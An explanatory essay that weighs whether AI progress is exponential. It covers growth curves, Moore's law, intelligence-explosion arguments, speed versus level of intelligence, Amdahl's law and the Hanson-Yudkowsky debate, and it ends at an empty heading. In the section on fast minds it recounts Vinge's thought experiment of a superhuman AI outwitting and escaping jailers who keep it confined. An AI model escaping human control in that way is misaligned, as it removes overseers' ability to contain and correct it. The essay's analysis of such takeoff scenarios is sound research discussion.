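# Is AI progress exponential? The arguments for and against, and what speed, level, modules and architecture have to do with it

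## What would it mean for AI to improve exponentially?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Savings grow this way at a fixed interest rate, as do bacteria while they have enough food and space. Researchers, company heads and journalists often use "exponential" to describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks for which people need thought. In everyday speech the word means little more than "very fast", but in mathematics it describes the shape of a curve over time. AI could therefore improve very fast without improving exponentially, or improve exponentially but slowly.

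Most of the dispute is about language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. After further work by their developers, they can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training is the learning phase, in which computers gradually adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. The frontier means the best models at a given date, and "AI progress" usually refers to improvement at the frontier rather than in the average product.

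### Four growth curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. The formula is x(t) = x₀ + at, where x₀ is the starting value, a the gain per year and t the time in years. A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 3 a year reaches 4, 7, 10 and 13 after one, two, three and four years.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, whereas linear growth adds the same amount. Its formula is x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/D), where x₀ is the starting value and D is the doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 4, 16, 64 and 256 at the end of its first four years. It grows by about 12% a month, or 300% a year, every year. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, applies the distinction to AI: under linear growth a system might gain a fixed number of new skills each year, while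 under exponential growth its abilities rise by a constant percentage.

Exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 1% a year grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double. A quantity that gains 100 every year grows only linearly, but for more than four years it would stay ahead of the one that doubles every six months.

An S-curve (also called a logistic or sigmoid curve) starts out nearly exponential, bends at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling, K. It follows the equation dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/K), where dx/dt is the growth per unit of time, r is the early exponential rate, and the term in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. While x is small, that term is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where x is half of K, and then slows. The general solution is x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) × e^(−rt)),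 where x₀ is the starting value. With the same early growth as before and a ceiling of 100, this becomes 100 / (1 + 99/4^t), which gives about 3.9, 13.9, 39 and 72 after one, two, three and four years. After one year the S-curve is about 3% below the exponential curve, and after four years the exponential quantity is about three and a half times as large.

Hyperbolic growth, by contrast, is faster than exponential growth. Its doubling time shrinks so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, so the second takes 5.4 months, the third 4.86, and so on. The total is 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The formula is x(t) = x₀ × (T/(T − t))^k, where T is the time at which the curve reaches infinity (here five years) and k sets how steeply it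 climbs (here about 6.6).

| Years | Linear, +3 a year | Exponential, doubling every 6 months | S-curve, ceiling 100 | Hyperbolic, each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 13.9 | 29 |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 39 | 415 |
| 4 | 13 | 256 | 72 | about 40,000 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 91 | infinite |

After one year the four columns are almost the same.

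Growth is faster than exponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is one kind, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. Some other kinds never do. For example, if the first doubling takes 6 months and the next ones take 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the nth taking 6/n months, the doubling time also falls towards zero. But the sum of those times has no limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. People who talk about "runaway" growth seldom specify which kind they mean.

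Since no real quantity can become infinite, a hyperbolic curve that fits real data must fail before T. In a well-known case from 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the curve implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the real margin of error was five and a half years either way.

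The formula's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed. But the population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk points out, because birth rates began to fall. The total population stayed close to the formula's projections for about three decades after that, so anyone who judged the formula by the total alone would have noticed the change a generation late.

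### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis shows

Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart, because taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log x = log x₀ + (log 2 / D) × t. The line's slope depends only on the doubling time, D, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

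In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil (2001) points out that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in the same length of time, and everybody noticed. Both are fourfold increases, so they have the same slope on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the earlier increase is invisible and the later one looks like a sudden surge. For the same reason, an exponential curve has no "knee" at which it takes off, and the point where it seems to bend depends on how far up the axis goes.

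A line that bends upwards on a logarithmic chart means faster-than-exponential growth. A line that bends downwards means slower growth, which may be an S-curve or linear. Logarithmic charts also make large gaps look small. In the third year of the example, the exponential curve stands at 64 and the S-curve at 39. That gap is about 0.7 of one doubling on a chart that has to show eight, and ordinary scatter in the data could hide it. This is partly why it is hard to fit S-curves to real measurements. A straight line describes only the dates for which there are data, and whether it continues depends on what has been causing the growth.

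### One slogan, three claims

"AI is improving exponentially" can mean at least three things. The input claim is that the resources going into AI grow exponentially, above all the computing power used for training. The ability claim is that the abilities of the best models grow exponentially. The self-improvement claim is that AI will do more and more of the research that produces better AI, so progress keeps getting faster.

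The input claim is the easiest to check, since computing power comes in units that anyone can count. But even if it is true, ability may not grow exponentially. Suppose the yearly figures in the example, 4, 16, 64 and 256, measure the computing power behind the best model. If ability rises with the square root of computing power, it reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of one year. If ability gains one point for every fourfold increase in computing power, it reaches 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth.

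The claim that AI ability grows exponentially also needs a unit in which "twice as able" means something. A model that scores 45% on a test can double its score only once, because the maximum is 100%. Time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a model can complete, are one attempt at a better unit.

These ideas often appear together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and its computing power, predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Strictly, this describes how capabilities grow with computing power, not how fast they grow over time. But the essay also discusses where "the exponential" is now, treating it as a curve through time, and adds that AI's capacity to build better AI may raise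 economic growth further. A reader who accepts the claim about computing power could end up believing the claims about time and economic growth as well.

The self-improvement claim was purely theoretical until November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

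Even if the rate of progress did double, growth would still be exponential. In the running example, the doubling time would fall from six months to three, and the quantity would grow sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold, but still by a constant percentage. Growth is faster than exponential only if the rate keeps rising, as the self-improvement claim requires. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it may well keep rising, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

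Cotra also treats overall ability as the same thing as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If each of those doubles every year, effective compute doubles every six months, and so, by this definition, does ability. Under any other definition, that conclusion would need evidence that effective compute tracks what models can do.

### Where the claim came from

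The input claim goes back to Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, looked at the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 at the time and had been rising by roughly "a factor of two per year". Moore saw no reason to expect the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975, though he called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". The projection held, but in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. So even the best-known exponential trend in technology got a new doubling time after a decade, which halved the slope of its line on a logarithmic chart.

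The statistician I. J. Good made the argument behind the self-improvement claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published the same year as Moore's article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

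The intelligence explosion argument doesn't include a growth rate or curve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes it from a general technological speedup and notes that reinvesting intelligence might fizzle out, yield steady growth or explode, depending on the returns on that reinvestment.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, joined the two lines of thought. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, then "an exponential runaway", largely because computer hardware had followed such a steady curve. In the vocabulary above, a runaway on ever shorter time scales would be faster than exponential. Vinge also said it might not happen if hardware levelled off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further.

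Kurzweil turned the idea into a "law of accelerating returns", according to which each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next. His main evidence was a logarithmic chart of 49 famous calculating machines and computers of the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The points curved upwards rather than forming a straight line, because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He derived it from a simple model in which computing power adds to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge adds to computing power. This feedback alone produces ordinary exponential growth, but if spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth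 rate rises with it. He made clear that growth on such a curve stays finite at every date, however steep it looks.

He also answered the objection that every trend runs out. He granted that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argued that when one technology nears its limit another takes over, and the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. Computing had already switched at least four times, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. This history is respectable evidence, but four switches are a small sample, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive in time to continue the trend.

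Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per dollar, so his best evidence bears on the input claim. He acknowledged that hardware as powerful as a brain was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and he looked mainly to the brain's design for the missing software.

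## Is a faster mind also a more able one?

Kurzweil's chart plots calculations per second, so it measures how fast machines run. A system's processing speed is how fast it works, while its level is how hard a problem it can solve, however much time it has. A computer that becomes twice as fast does in one day what used to take two, but its level may stay the same. Processing speed and the amount of finished work could therefore grow exponentially for years without any rise in level.

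### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished faster minds from better ones while asking whether people could keep a machine of greater-than-human intelligence confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out, and three years for them would be about a minute and a half for the jailers. Vinge called a mind that is human but fast "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be better in some way that speed alone can't provide.

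To show the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used the dog example to argue that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes his argument, no amount of extra speed will let a dog beat a decent human player at chess.

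The example is convincing about dogs, but it doesn't show whether humans have a similar limit. Perhaps there is a threshold somewhere above dogs, past which a mind can learn anything if it has enough time.

### Is there a level at which speed is enough?

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) looked for such a threshold. He began with the fact that general-purpose computers can all compute the same things, given enough memory, so a difference in speed implies no difference in "ultimate function".

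Still, Hall admitted that it is difficult not to think of a mind running at 1,000 times human speed as more powerful than a human one. He assumed that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same price. That requires speed to double every year. With the two-year doubling time that Moore adopted in 1975, the gain would be only 32-fold. At 1,000 times human speed, Hall reckoned, the AI could take a college course with all its homework in 10 minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. He also had it reading an average book in one second, which is too fast, because one second at that speed equals only about 17 minutes of human reading. People already do everything on his list, though more slowly.

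Hall's threshold is the level at which a learning program can go on improving itself without limit. He called this "universality", by analogy with a universal computer, which can run any program. Speed would be enough for a mind at that level, since it would need only time, but a mind below it would eventually get stuck, however fast it ran. Universality requires more than the ability to build an equally clever machine, because that machine might only be able to build another just as clever.

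Animals are evidence against universality. Crows, parrots, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each has a clear limit on the concepts it can form, and chimpanzees would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they worked on it. Humans may just have a higher limit. Children learn quickly and in fixed phases, as with language, then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world, and nobody has seen a person go through runaway self-improvement.

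The history of AI supported the same conclusion when Hall wrote. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement as a topic, but after half a century every program that tried it had eventually stopped improving. Hall also gives a theoretical reason for this. Any learner needs a bias, meaning a built-in preference for some kinds of explanation over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, so a learner quick enough to be useful may never be fully general. The historical evidence is now dated. Hall described a divide between programs that learned from experience in one narrow area and general programs that people had to write by hand. Language models have crossed that divide by learning about almost every subject from text, though this doesn't make them universal in Hall's sense.

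Hall supports universality with a result by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose method of "algorithmic probability" can in principle find every regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Evolution is also encouraging, because if search always stopped making progress, life should have got stuck at single cells.

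Hall finds the scientific community the most compelling example. An individual has a limited memory, ages, dies, and may cling to a mistaken theory for decades, but the community outlives its members and eventually replaces theories that fail. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. Anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them, so universality would require nothing above human level. This is good evidence that numbers and time can achieve a great deal, but weaker evidence that there is no limit, because science could have a limit that a few centuries of work haven't revealed. The members must also have reached some minimum level already, since a community of chimpanzees would not make this kind of progress.

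Hall suspected that this minimum lies slightly above the average person. He put the IQ of a research scientist at about 140 and noted that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. So he asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself in an exponential takeoff. These numbers are weak evidence, because IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, as Hall says, and the share of people who become scientists depends partly on how many jobs there are. But if there is a threshold, the same thousandfold gain in speed could produce either a large one-off increase in output or a process that keeps accelerating, depending on whether the AI is above it.

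Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined, because machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists and then form a community. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. This was a poor guess about which skills would come first, since programming is one of the things language models do best.

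### How speed and level work together

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as independent by definition, so a system that only gets faster has not become more intelligent. He contrasts Good's intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion", an argument Solomonoff set out in 1985. In a speed explosion, human-level machines design faster processors, run on them, and finish the next design sooner. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, the first takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This growth is hyperbolic and doesn't require the machines' level of intelligence to rise.

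A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but Chalmers thinks they would work particularly well together. Suppose each new machine is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. If speed stayed constant and each generation took two years, intelligence would grow exponentially, doubling about every 14.5 years. When speed doubles as well, eight generations take just under four years instead of sixteen, and produce a machine 256 times as fast and 2.1 times as intelligent as the first. Faster processing can therefore turn exponential growth in the level of intelligence into hyperbolic growth, even if it never raises the level of any single machine.

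This assumes that every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence rises by only about 21% in total, however many generations there are. Chalmers argues that even then, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, found it harder to separate speed from ability. If a mind and its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes for the mind. People in a simulation, for example, couldn't tell if someone moved it to a faster computer. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of its own time. Its decisions should improve, though perhaps only until it has learned all it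 can from the information it has.

How much a mind's results improve with speed depends on how the mind works. Many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. A chess program that looks further ahead finds better moves, so a faster computer makes it a stronger player under a tournament clock. Its level in the strict sense hasn't changed, because the slower computer would have found the same moves with unlimited time. But time is limited in practice, so a large enough gain in speed looks just like a rise in level. Other algorithms, usually ones that have to learn about complicated situations, stop improving at a mediocre result, and extra speed only helps them reach it sooner.

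Hutter also considers how much room for improvement a problem leaves. Tic-tac-toe has an easily learned perfect strategy that no mind can improve on, however fast. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but working it out in full isn't feasible, so players can keep improving without reaching it. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the best possible performance in the world at large, though he can't rule it out. He also notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

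The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, and need not be faster at anything. Only the quality form has a higher level by definition.

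Bostrom earlier took a narrower view of collective intelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he denied that the scientific community was a superintelligence, because it isn't a single intellect and nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. On speed versus quality, he wrote in a short piece for the website Edge that better architectures and learning algorithms might prove even more important than faster processing, though they are harder to predict.

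### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Some research takes time no matter how fast the researcher thinks. In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly disputes the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody will discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing papers. Somebody has to experiment on living cells, and their slow metabolism makes the experiments slow. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

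Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. If the researchers think 1,000 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to 0.09 weeks, or about 15 hours, but the 10 weeks of waiting remain. The project now takes 10.09 weeks, so a thousandfold gain in processing speed has made the research only about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster.

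In general, if w is the share of time spent waiting and s is the speedup of everything else, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s). Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who examined how much a computer gains from having many processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967).

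| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If half the time is spent waiting, going from 10 to 1,000 times faster thinking barely increases the overall speed. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would fit the bottom row and a modest speedup of the whole process equally well.

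Waiting also changes the outcome of the speed explosion. Suppose that 10% of the first two-year design cycle, or 2.4 months, is waiting time that never shrinks. The next three cycles then take 1.1, 0.65 and 0.43 years, and no cycle can take less than 0.2 years. After four years the machines have completed three cycles and are eight times as fast, whereas in the original argument they would be infinitely fast by then. The doubling time eventually levels off near 2.4 months, so hyperbolic growth turns into exponential growth, which would still be very quick at about 32-fold a year.

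Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think AI will far surpass humans, accept the arithmetic but doubt that the waiting time is fixed. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which makes the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast. Unlike the shopper, researchers can often shorten the part that remains by finding a quicker test, running many rough tests at once, or noticing that old data already contain the answer. If they halved the 10 weeks of waiting in the example above, the maximum gain would rise from tenfold to twentyfold.

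Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early on a fifteen-year schedule and used improved methods to map most of the genome in its final two years. This shows that people can ease a bottleneck, although two years out of fifteen is a modest saving. The reply also depends partly on level, because a fast mind has more hours to look for a better experiment, but it may take someone of Einstein's ability to see that known oddities in Mercury's orbit already support a new theory of gravity. There may also be no good substitute for waiting when a study needs to find out whether patients are still alive five years after a treatment.

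### When speed can do the work of a higher level

In one sense, enough speed can always make up for a low level. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom 1997), a playful post to a mailing list, describes how to get genius from twenty poodles. A trainer teaches them the basic operations of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Coloured lights are the input and the push of a paw is the output. The trainer then copies the dogs' brains onto an immensely fast computer, where they follow instructions written on a virtual tape. Taking the majority answer corrects the mistakes of any dog that gets bored. If the tape contains a program that simulates a human genius, the poodles will produce works of genius.

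The speed would have to be enormous. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the poodles need one second for each operation, a single second of the genius's thought would take them about 32 million years at normal speed. They also wouldn't understand any of it, because the level comes from a program that somebody else had to write. Yudkowsky (1997) replied the same day that a sped-up brain counts as a superintelligence if intelligence means computing power, but not if it means smartness. So speed can replace level when a suitable program already exists, but the poodle example doesn't show how to find one.

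Without such a program, speed helps most with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof or software with thorough tests. Suppose a system solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in 500 attempts it is over 99%. A fast mind can make these attempts one after another, and many copies can make them at the same time. Either way, the system looks more able. But if the chance of success per attempt is zero, as for the dog at chess, more attempts don't help. They also help much less when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with most long-range political forecasts.

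Running more copies of a mind is less flexible than speeding it up. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person who thought and acted ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only slightly sooner. Copies suit work that divides into independent parts, but they spend time communicating and can't shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Identical copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so 500 attempts by copies of one mind may be worth far fewer than 500 independent ones. Hall worried similarly that a single sped-up scientist might become too set in his ways to give up a wrong theory.

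The growth of human science is a rough test of what happens when more minds of the same level work on a problem. Phil Goetz, commenting under *Superintelligence 5*, said he had counted advances on four lists and found that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. Other readers objected that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and that people only ever pick out a few top-level advances, however much work lies beneath them. Goetz's informal count can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that we shouldn't expect a thousand times as many minds to make a thousand times as many breakthroughs.

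Speed can also lead to a higher level indirectly. Bostrom holds that speed, collective and quality superintelligences have the same indirect reach, meaning the tasks they can do by first building something else, because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one, but only if it were already good enough at AI research. A dog's mind would not be, however fast it ran. Hall was guessing at where that ability begins when he asked about IQs of 100 and 140.

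## Does progress come from many separate parts or from changes in architecture?

A fast mind designing a better one could improve the modules one at a time or change the architecture. A module is a part of a system that serves a particular kind of task and that engineers can improve separately. The architecture is the overall design, which determines how the parts learn and work together. If ability comes mostly from modules, progress should consist of thousands of small gains and look fairly steady. If it comes mostly from architecture, progress should come in jumps, because one change could raise many abilities at once.

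### The Hanson-Yudkowsky dispute

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the posts and a transcript of the live debate. "Foom" is their name for a scenario in which one small project builds an AI that improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Both men expected machines to do most mental work eventually, and Hanson thought it quite likely that the economy would then grow much faster. But he doubted that one project could pull so far ahead.

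Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. A system with broad abilities probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He compared a mind to New York, whose value comes mainly from the many people there doing specific things. A planner could find plenty wrong with the city's layout, but a better-designed city in the desert wouldn't attract many people. His example from history was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but these inventions don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few key ones.

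Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take about ten more big insights, and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this was mostly intuition. He also pointed out that humans have only about 30,000 genes for the whole body, so the brain's basic design can't be very complicated. That is a fair point about the design, but the gene count is weak evidence of how much a brain has to learn before the design is useful. Hanson's "content" includes everything a mind knows, along with its routines and strategies.

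Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a system is limited by that part's share of the total work. Suppose a mind divides its work evenly among 1,000 modules. Making one of them infinitely fast would speed up the whole by only 0.1%. But if all 1,000 rely on the same learning method, making that method ten times as efficient could improve every module.

### What separates humans from chimpanzees

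Yudkowsky's main evidence for architecture was the human brain. The human and chimpanzee lines split about five million years ago, which he considered too short a time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas, though some are larger in humans. Yet chimpanzees do no science, even though they know things that humans don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch. He inferred that a small change in architecture had raised nearly every mental ability at once.

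Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Language let humans build up knowledge over generations, whereas each chimpanzee starts almost from scratch. He also suspected that chimpanzees lag more in social skills than in thinking, and could do many jobs if they were willing to take orders. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee) that grew up among people and picked up some remarkable skills but never became a scientist.

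Even if culture explains most of the gap, something in the human brain had to make culture possible, and that may well count as a change in architecture. Hanson was willing to grant this, but asked how many more such changes there could be. One example in five million years is too little evidence to tell. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, interview notes by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

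Another reply to Hanson is that the brain's modules grow out of one general learning system. Evolution never selected anyone for chemistry or programming, so people can't have inborn modules for them. If people learn those skills with the same machinery, better machinery would improve all of them, however many modules an adult brain contains. Defenders of modules answer that the brain could be like a toolbox, which has no special tool for building wardrobes but still contains separate tools, and a better saw doesn't improve the hammer. Brain anatomy alone hasn't settled this, but modern AI provides some evidence.

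### One architecture, many kinds of training

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence for his side. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and they learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and didn't learn from human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, so a simpler architecture had surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that simple tools have long been superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that one more such tool is little evidence about systems that must do almost everything.

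Language models are a better test because they handle a much wider range of tasks. Nearly all of them use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that lets a model relate each word in a text directly to the others. The same design works for images and speech. OpenAI did not have to write a separate module for each skill in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of its early language models. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that these models combined an off-the-shelf transformer with a lot of computing power and beat many specialised algorithms.

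Even so, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores their predictions in hindsight, judges that Hanson probably did a little better overall. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, was a dead end. But he expected rival AI projects to have incompatible designs, so that improvements would stay with whoever made them. Hanson expected designs to converge and improvements to spread, and they did. Yudkowsky also thought that algorithms mattered far more than hardware, and estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Such a program may still be possible, but the field advanced by using vastly more computing power. The transformer supports Yudkowsky's view that a single architecture can be very general, but it also supports Hanson's view that improvements spread beyond the project that makes them.

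More recent progress seems to fit Hanson's view better. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so developers build training tasks for one kind of work after another. They also give models tools, such as web search and the ability to run programs, which add skills without changing the architecture.

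These additions aren't fully separate modules, because one network learns from all the tasks and decides when to use each tool. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson himself quotes the counter-argument that if many AI services need similar faculties, combining them in one system would probably be more efficient.

### How much came from a few large changes?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out how much past progress came from large inventions and how much from small ones. They started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000. That is a doubling of efficiency about every eight months.

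They first tested common improvements on small transformers, changing one component at a time. Most saved less than half of the computing power. They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. LSTMs, the leading language architecture before 2017, read a text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. When they extended the trend to the computing power of 2023, most of the advantage came from the switch to early transformers, which alone accounted for a 352-fold gain.

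The other large change was a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training text. Because efficiency gains multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to compare them. The table shows the number of doublings, based on rounded figures.

| Change, 2012–2023 | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
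| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All smaller changes together | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, which strongly supports architecture if the figures are right. But the total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and the largest figure depends on a long extrapolation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research institute Epoch AI, criticised the paper's earlier version for "heroically extrapolating" across a factor of 100,000. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two architectures' scaling trends by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the progress. Nobody has checked the extrapolation by training an LSTM at the scale of a 2023 frontier model.

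The paper also includes no experiments on training data, which may matter more than any recent change in design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so these results leave out the largest architectural change. They also caution that careful selection of text may help large models less, and that much of the work on architecture made large training runs possible.

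### Do the gains multiply?

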